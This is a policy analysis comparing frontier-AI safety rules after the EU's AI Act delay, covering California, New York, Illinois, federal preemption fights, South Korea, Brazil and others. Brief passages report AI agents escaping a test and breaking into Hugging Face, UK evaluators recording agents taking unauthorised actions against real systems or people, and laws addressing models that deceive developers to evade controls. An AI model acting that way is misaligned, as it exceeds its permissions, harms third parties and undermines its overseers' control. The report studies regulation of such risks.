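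They compared the edits with a timeline of events and concluded that product launches and regulators' actions were the main causes of change. Companies often responded late to regulators. In one of their examples of enforcement, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million under privacy law, partly because the company had not told users enough about what it did with their data.

Even if the AI Act influenced companies, these documents might show little sign of it. The newest privacy policies in the collection took effect in July 2025, a month before the Act's GPAI duties began, and the Act does not focus on privacy notices. Tao and colleagues also found that providers sometimes replaced the name of a specific law with a broader phrase. Searching the policies for "AI Act" would therefore miss some of the Act's influence, while counting citations in company reports probably overstates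 it.

Neither study measured whether a frontier developer tested a model more thoroughly, secured it better or delayed its release in America. Finding out would require dated records of what each developer did before the Code, what it did afterwards and why it changed. The AI Office can demand many of these records, but it has little reason to ask whether a company treats Americans as well as it treats Europeans.

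### What developers said about the delay

Developers' public complaints were mostly about Europe. In the July 2025 letter asking for a pause, the heads of Mistral and other European companies called for an "innovation-friendly regulatory approach", according to RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025). A Commission spokesperson replied on 4 July that the Act would follow its legal timetable. Later that month, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign the Code. He said that Meta shared the companies' concerns and that the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and use there.

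These companies had a commercial interest in describing the rules as costly, so their statements are weak evidence of how much the rules cost. The statements are also a poor guide to the rules' effect abroad. A company that expected to apply the Code everywhere would have had reason to complain about its costs in America too, but it may have seen no advantage in raising those costs with European officials.

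The Omnibus left the developers' own safety duties in place, so a developer that cut back its testing afterwards would have had no new legal excuse. It might have guessed that a Commission eager to promote competitiveness would not enforce those duties, but that guess became riskier after the AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026.

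## Did American lawmakers copy, replace or resist the EU's approach?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the EU's, but according to the legislative record, they came mainly from an expert report that California's governor commissioned and from policies that companies had already published. Congress has passed no comparable law. The Trump administration has pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules and has tried to stop American states from writing their own.

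### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December and a heavily rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
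|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Very similar to California; audits only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Published, with redactions | Published | Published |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; initial report in 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Required for significant safety incidents |
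| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of the model under the Code, with exceptions | No audit; developer describes how it uses third parties | No audit | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

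AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, secures unreleased models and uses outside evaluators. The company must follow its framework, but the law sets no standard for the content. Developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", the Assembly committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

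Like SB 53, the EU Code lets companies choose their own limits on acceptable risk, but it requires them to examine four specified risks and forbids them to proceed if they judge the risks unacceptable. Under SB 53, a developer could comply by following its own framework, even if that framework is vague.

The penalties differ even more. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large, and 0.0025% for a company with $40 billion in revenue. Several violations would cost more, but the attorney general must sue to collect. SB 53 gives no state official the power to test a model or order it off the market.

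California requires more public disclosure than the EU. Anyone can read a Californian framework, whereas the public may see only a summary of a European one. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can still abandon a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but if the promise was in the framework it published under SB 53, it must explain the change publicly, not just to a regulator. This duty directly supports safety norms, because norms depend on people being able to demand an explanation.

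SB 53 is also clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company never sells. Developers' frameworks must cover the risks of using such models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In Europe, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act's safety duties cover a model before it reaches the market.

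### Models between the two thresholds

Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^25 operations and sells it in both California and Europe. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk because its training computation is five times the European threshold, so the company has all the extra duties for such models. Under SB 53, it is not a frontier model because it used only half the necessary computation. The company therefore owes California no framework or incident reports for it, even if tests show that it can help someone make a biological weapon.

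Further training could change that, since SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. If the company used another 6×10^25 operations to teach the model to write software, the total would reach 1.1×10^26 and the law would apply.

California's requirements also depend on revenue. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 2×10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents there, but it does not need a safety framework. In the EU, it would have all the duties for systemic-risk models, which apply regardless of revenue.

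According to Schwab and colleagues, published estimates of training computation put Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below the threshold in California's SB 53. The law therefore probably doesn't apply to Mistral, the leading developer based in the EU.

The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, and California legislators used it in a 2024 bill before they used it in SB 53. New York and the leading bill in Congress use the same threshold. If the EU stopped enforcing its duties for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, none of these American rules would replace them.

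### Which incidents must companies report?

California's 15-day deadline resembles the EU's but applies to far fewer events. If criminals used a model to steal an insurer's customer records, the EU Code would give the developer five days to report it, while California would almost certainly require no report. SB 53 covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

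Under SB 53, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one is harmed. The requirement applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, this requirement was the only part of the law's definition of a reportable incident that could plausibly have applied. The escape alone was not enough, because the agents would also have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

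Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined why rules like these miss incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten cases, including AI-assisted espionage and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but less well for near misses and gradual harm.

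They found the same weaknesses in the AI Act and SB 53. Both laws mostly apply only after harm occurs, but a developer that sees its model help someone make a weapon may never learn what that person did next. Neither law combines related incidents, so the scale of harm could also be missed in cases like that of Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. EU financial law already avoids this problem by requiring banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

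In other respects, the two laws have different weaknesses. The AI Act counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, which developers may struggle to detect in their own data. California's numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but they exclude many harms that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

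For stolen models, the gap is wider than they describe. The definition they quote comes from SB 53's whistleblower provisions and includes property damage, but the one that governs developers' own reports includes only death and bodily injury.

Legislators had considered a broader rule. The bill at first required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's parameters, whether or not anyone was hurt, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing. Legislators then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis. They limited some incident categories to actual harm, dropped audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

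New York's final law gives developers less time than California's to report a critical safety incident, but it adopts California's definition of one, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Both laws therefore require developers to report the same few kinds of events.

### Where the state laws came from

SB 53 could seem to fulfil Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that California might follow the EU on AI. It became law two months after the final EU Code appeared and, like the Code, requires frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports.

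California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, before the EU had published even a first draft of its Code, and the bill already contained most of the ideas that SB 53 shares with the Code. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, assess risks, undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 turned much of that advice into law.

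The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a 13-page summary of the bill and the arguments about it for senators, never mentions the EU. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, credited the expert report. The groups that sponsored the bill agreed. They said the framework requirement was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made" and called the bill's demands on large developers "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

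SB 53 itself contains the same explanation. Its findings state that major developers had already established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law made this existing practice compulsory. It names no EU law, and although it allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, it has no such provision for a European rule.

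In an open letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU Code was therefore part of the debate, but it was a company that raised it, as a way to avoid duplicate paperwork. Legislators did not take up the suggestion.

New York's final law came largely from California's. Hochul complained in a memorandum that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026). Illinois modelled its law in significant part on both (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).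 The sponsors of the three laws later wrote jointly to frontier developers, and their announcement, published by Capitol Releases, said that New York had built on California's SB 53.

European ideas may still have influenced American lawmakers indirectly, because the same experts were advising, or at least informing, lawmakers on both continents. The Assembly committee's July analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also helped to chair the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. American politicians also gain little from crediting Brussels, so they may have learned from it without saying so.

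But a shared source would explain the resemblance more simply. SB 53 wrote the companies' existing frameworks into law, and the EU Code probably drew on them too, so the two would look alike even if neither influenced the other.

### Have the states taken over the EU's role?

Some American lawyers think the states have created a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws work as a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers will offer their models in these states and everywhere else in the country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) largely agrees. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

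This is Bradford's mechanism operating inside the United States. A published framework is especially hard to confine to one state, because people in Texas or Kenya can read it too. Newsom hoped for this kind of influence, and IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quotes him calling the law a chance to provide a blueprint "beyond our borders".

The state laws don't show that states were replacing the EU. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, and New York's legislature had passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, so neither could have been a response to the delay. The Illinois law came after EU negotiators had agreed on the Omnibus, but its supporters pointed to the lack of federal legislation. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according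 to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

The EU kept its duties on frontier models, so it also left no gap there for the states to fill. The state laws set lower fines than the EU's, cover a narrower range of models and incidents, and give regulators less power over a dangerous model. They require more public explanation, and from 2028 Illinois will have the only compulsory annual audit.

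Outside evaluators under the EU Code test what a model can do. Illinois auditors will instead check whether a company kept to its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If the framework promised two days of tests for cyberattacks, an auditor could confirm that the tests took place without finding out whether two days were enough.

The state laws make people outside both jurisdictions less likely to lose the benefit of companies' frameworks. Even if the Commission never fined a frontier developer, the largest American companies would still have to publish frameworks and follow them, though they could publish weaker ones.

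### American pressure on Brussels

The Trump administration responded to the EU's delay by pressing for further changes to its digital rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told European officials in November 2025 that the Omnibus proposal did not go far enough, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. He said any relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on such changes.

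Lutnick's main targets were the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI leadership and competitiveness, as Perugini reports in *Europe's regulatory double bind* (2026). Neither official singled out the safety duties for frontier models in these remarks.

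Lutnick spoke a few days after the Commission published the Omnibus proposal, so his demand cannot have caused it. Earlier pressure might have contributed. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had told American diplomats to lobby against EU digital rules, and the US government had reportedly considered sanctions against officials who helped draft them. Perugini, who believes the EU is losing control over its own rules, concedes that public sources do not show how much external pressure mattered compared with delays to the technical standards.

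Later events suggest that American influence has limits. The EU kept its obligations for frontier developers, and in July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, the trade law the United States used to impose tariffs on China in 2018.

The threat gives the Commission another reason to hesitate before fining OpenAI or Anthropic, so the AI Act may become riskier to enforce even though its text stays the same. The lack of fines so far is not evidence of this hesitation, because the power to impose them is still too new.

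### Washington against the states

The administration has been just as hostile to state AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried to block them first, by putting a ten-year ban in a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then turned to executive powers. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order and what followed. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments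 on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. None of these was a statute, and Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency can cancel state laws.

White House pressure had more effect on bills than on existing frontier laws. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as SB 53. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

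Colorado is a closer parallel to the EU's delay. Its AI Act of 2024 covered companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring, as the EU's high-risk rules do. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Lawmakers in both the EU and the US thus retreated from rules on applications of AI, while the rules for frontier developers survived.

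In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft federal law that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the draft as an attempt to involve the whole government in AI policy. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block on state laws.

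Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill in that form, it would adopt those states' threshold while preventing other states from passing similar laws.

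### Developers and the White House accord

Anthropic supported SB 53 in the legislature but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported California's AI safety bills in 2026. On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

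Trade associations have been less willing. They opposed AB 1405, a California bill on registering AI auditors that includes rules against conflicts of interest, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. Several also opposed SB 53 or demanded changes to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic may want mandatory rules because they fear what a careless competitor could do, but they also have commercial reasons. A law that requires what they already do adds little to their work and makes their rivals do the same, and a national law could spare them from complying with 50 different state laws. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they accept stricter rules, though it does show that they no longer treat voluntary promises as sufficient, at least in public.

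The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

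Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, and xAI had accepted only its safety chapter, yet both signed the American accord. The Code helps a regulator judge whether a company is complying with a law that carries large fines, whereas a company that breaks the accord risks only political displeasure. But the two documents also contain different commitments, so the companies' choices do not prove that they object only to enforcement.

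The accord does support one norm, that somebody outside the company should check its work. Illinois had made such checks mandatory 12 weeks earlier, and California's legislators had dropped them a year before that. The accord has no legal force, so developers must still follow the state laws.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so many voters may have cared more about a data centre near their home than about frontier safety.

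Trahan has since begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. Under an outline from 19 November, the bill would set a minimum standard that overrides weaker state laws but lets states keep or pass more protective ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan had not released the full text.

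Industry still wants uniform rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A minimum standard would not guarantee uniformity, because each state could add to it. Butler replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to go further.

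The Democrats cannot pass such a law alone because they will have fewer than the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate. They will also have far fewer than the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto, and Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. The states face fewer obstacles. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature in 2027, this time as a senator.

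## How did other countries respond to the EU's change of course?

Most countries outside Europe had never put binding safety duties on frontier developers, so they had little to repeal when the EU changed course. Canada, Britain and Japan had already chosen lighter rules by the time the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and a stricter bill reached Kenya's Senate in February.

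### A map of twenty jurisdictions

The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 study in which Schwab and colleagues map twenty jurisdictions they call AI middle powers. These host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They include the EU itself, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru, but not the United States or China.

The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and made a separate record of each provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so readers can tell whether a country has no such provision or the search was unfinished.

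The paper lists 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of them (22%) were in binding law. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, according to the abstract (the conclusion gives fifteen). Most governments have therefore addressed these risks in writing, but few can force developers to do anything. The EU and Brazil together held more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

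Even binding provisions rarely apply to the company that built the model. Britain has 12 binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose AI models. In Brazil, courts that use generative AI must report serious problems within 72 hours, but this rule does not cover the model's developer. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample that legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

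Binding rules on evaluation are also rare. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, of which six were binding. Their abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but South Korea may be an exception, because their analysis counts Article 30 of its AI law as such a duty. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

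Countries that borrowed from the AI Act mostly took its high-risk category. None adopted its category of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by name. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, so the delay is more likely to influence foreign rules on hiring software than those on frontier models.

The study, a working paper, cannot show what the delay caused because it covers the rules only as they stood on 30 July 2026, three days after the Omnibus entered into force, and there is no matching count from before the Commission's proposal. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge makes the EU's coverage look more complete. They studied the texts of the rules and did not observe whether anyone follows or enforces them.

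### South Korea

South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach to frontier models. It passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, according to the US International Trade Administration. The law took effect on 22 January 2026.

South Korea's duties for frontier AI start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies whose systems exceed it may have to write a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect people in South Korea. OpenAI and Google have to appoint a local representative, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

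As Schwab and colleagues explain, South Korea's frontier duties apply to a model that passes the computation threshold only if it is also state of the art and poses a severe enough risk. A model trained with 3×10^26 operations passes that threshold but could still fall outside the duties. The EU would presume that the same model poses systemic risk, and the company would have to argue that it does not.

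When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials called the frontier duties a world first, although the EU's frontier duties had applied since August 2025. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and companies pay only if they ignore an order to correct a breach. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties.

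Experts disagree about how much the EU influenced South Korea's AI law. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes the law as drawing on international discussions, including the EU's Act, and defining AI similarly. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* stresses the differences, since the Korean law has no category for general-purpose AI and bans nothing outright. The Korean law also lacks the EU Act's exemption for research and testing before release, which is at the centre of the dispute over whether the EU's Act covered the agents that escaped during tests in 2026. South Korea's ministry might avoid that dispute, but only for a model that met all three conditions.

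Korean officials said they might extend the grace period depending on how international standards and market conditions develop. This would let them follow a European delay, but they did not present the grace period as a response to one. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, argued that South Korea had moved too early, while the EU was still phasing in its rules. He quoted Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the country's Startup Alliance, who asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" The Alliance's survey of 101 local AI start-ups found that 98% had no system for complying.

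South Korea has since amended the law without suspending it. The changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026, require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. They also support people who have trouble using AI. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still unsure which systems counted as "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of high-risk.

South Korean legislators proposed nine more amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, as 안 reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would let the government designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. Like the EU's changes, these proposals combine looser rules for everyday uses with continued attention to the most dangerous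 models. But the security bill's sponsors cited new threats from high-performance models, which would have worried them whatever the EU did.

### Japan, Britain and Canada

In May 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI that sets no penalties for developers. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant Japanese provisions, none of them in binding law. The most demanding are in a 2026 guideline that applies only to companies selling generative AI to the government. It requires them to complete conformity checks and tests, with one check before release and another after any major update to the model.

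However, Japanese companies may be under more pressure to comply than the rules' voluntary status suggests. An expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the expert's example, ministries issued guidance on security screening for telecommunications suppliers without naming a company, but everyone knew which supplier they meant. Japan's voluntary rules could therefore change behaviour more than a binding law that nobody enforces.

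Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but two years later it had apparently passed no such law. The country relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies choose to submit. The institute can look for dangerous abilities and try to break a model's safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot make a developer change anything.

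Its tests still produce information that regulators elsewhere need. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases, across ten rounds of evaluation, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has powers over developers but depends largely on what they report.

Canada came closer to copying the EU. From 2022, its legislators worked on an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that resembled the European proposal, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In its 2026 strategy, the government committed to expanding Canada's AI safety institute but put no new duties on developers. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority was commercialising AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers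 have not signed it.

### Brazil

Of the large countries that followed the EU's approach, Brazil has the bill that is furthest along. Its Senate passed PL 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Before the vote, senators softened the bill by leaving social media algorithms off the high-risk list, as opposition members wanted, according to Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial; texto vai à Câmara*.

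The bill would require developers to assess systemic risks, have their models evaluated and report serious incidents, though it leaves the reporting deadline to regulators. It has made little progress in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In May 2025 the Chamber appointed a deputy to prepare an opinion on the bill, but he had not filed one by 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). If the Chamber changes the text, the bill must return to the Senate. Most of its provisions would take effect two years after publication, so they could not apply before late 2028.

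A narrower rival bill, PL 762/2026, appeared in Brazil in February 2026, three months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) explains that the older bill would create a general framework for all AI, while the new one concentrates on sectors where a mistake can endanger lives or deprive people of rights or essential services. The Commission's proposal could have encouraged the new bill's sponsors, but they could equally have been responding to the Brazilian companies and politicians who had been trying to weaken the older bill since before the Senate vote.

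The United States has also put pressure on Brazil. In July 2026 it announced a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods after an investigation that covered digital trade. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce later warned Brazil against "repeating Europe's mistakes", but it was objecting to a bill on competition between digital platforms.

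The Chamber of Deputies passed that competition bill anyway on 3 December. The government said it wanted to follow Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had recently updated their competition laws (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026)). A year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Brazilian deputies were still willing to regulate large technology companies and learn from Europe. This makes it less likely that the AI bill stalled because Brazil had lost faith in European rules.

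### China

Unlike these countries, China can regulate frontier developers where they build their models. It has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, China has since developed its own AI safety framework and made proposals for global governance, while the state supports the industry with chips, data and computing power.

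The Chinese government did not need a European example to write these rules, so a delay in Europe gives it little reason to change them. EU requirements matter to Chinese developers mainly when they sell in Europe. Most of the Chinese developers that the AI Accountability Lab checked had not published the training summaries that the EU requires.

### Few copies, some demanding drafts

In an article that appears to date from 2025, Anda Bologa of CEPA found that few countries had copied the AI Act. Peru had passed two AI laws that echoed it, and Norway was incorporating the Act into national law. Among other countries, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Brazil's bill was on its way to the lower house. The article treats Canada's bill as pending, but it had lapsed in January 2025, so Brazil was probably the only one of the two still considering such a law.

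Peru requires almost nothing of frontier developers, though a count of countries with "EU-style" laws would include it. Schwab and colleagues found one type of Peruvian rule relevant to general-purpose models, a prohibition in criminal law. Peru had no requirements for risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting.

Bologa's explanations for why other countries have not copied the Act all concern the law as the EU passed it. The Act combines product safety checks, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even European lawyers find hard to follow. The EU also moved ahead of international efforts to agree on common rules, and the Act makes companies pay for much of their compliance before they can sell anything. Governments that wanted lighter rules had these reasons not to copy it before the Commission proposed any delay.

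The Elcano Royal Institute adds that the Act relies on other EU laws to cover many dangers. A country that copied only the Act would not get Europe's laws on online platforms or cyberattacks, and would probably not want to adopt them all. The institute also warned that the Omnibus could damage the EU's reputation by narrowing the Act. One gap it identified was that the Act did not ban AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. The final Omnibus added that ban.

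Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile are the best evidence against the claim that few countries want strict rules. All four would require developers to assess systemic risks and evaluate their models. In Kenya and Nigeria, a regulator would also accredit independent AI auditors. Kenya would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, which almost no other country in the study has given to a specialised AI body. If the bills passed, developers' duties in these countries would be among the most demanding outside the EU.

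None of these bills has passed, and the Kenyan and Nigerian ones are still in committee. Chile's bill, introduced in 2024, has the weakest prospects. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. One of them said that the text was closely modelled on the EU's Act and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

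Even if one of these drafts became law, OpenAI or Anthropic might not obey it. Kenya can threaten to close its market, but that market is far smaller than Europe's, and a developer might withdraw rather than pay for a separate set of audits. The drafts are better evidence of what these governments want from developers than of what developers will do. They also fit an earlier forecast by Siegmann and Anderljung that smaller trading partners would be the most likely to copy the Act.

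### Which changes came first?

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, so the proposal cannot have caused a country to choose lighter rules before then. The table compares the date of each country's choice with the date of the proposal.

| Country | Before the proposal | Afterwards | Could the Omnibus have caused a lighter turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | General AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | Larger safety institute, no duty on developers | No, the bill had already lapsed |
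| United Kingdom | Sector rules and voluntary testing | Still no duty on model developers | No, the approach was already light |
| Japan | Law without penalties, May 2025 | New checks for government suppliers | No, the law came first |
| Switzerland | Government rejected an EU-style law | Still no duty on model developers | No, the decision came first |
| South Korea | Law passed in December 2024 | Law in force; bills to tighten and loosen it | No clear lighter turn |
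| Brazil | Senate passed its bill; the lower house then stalled | Narrower rival bill, February 2026 | Possibly, for the rival bill only |
| Chile | EU-style bill introduced in 2024 | New government has not supported it | Possibly, but the election is a simpler explanation |
| South Africa | No rules for general-purpose models | Draft AI policy withdrawn, April 2026 | Possibly, on timing alone |
| Nigeria | No binding rules for general-purpose models | Demanding bill, dated November 2025 | No, it proposed stricter rules |
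| Kenya | National strategy, no binding rules | Demanding bill, February 2026 | No, it proposed stricter rules |

Some governments may have anticipated the delay, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the liability directive, and European companies were publicly asking for a pause by July. A stricter test would therefore count only decisions made before February 2025. Canada's bill meets that test but Japan's law does not, although Japan had preferred voluntary rules for years and had no EU-style law to abandon.

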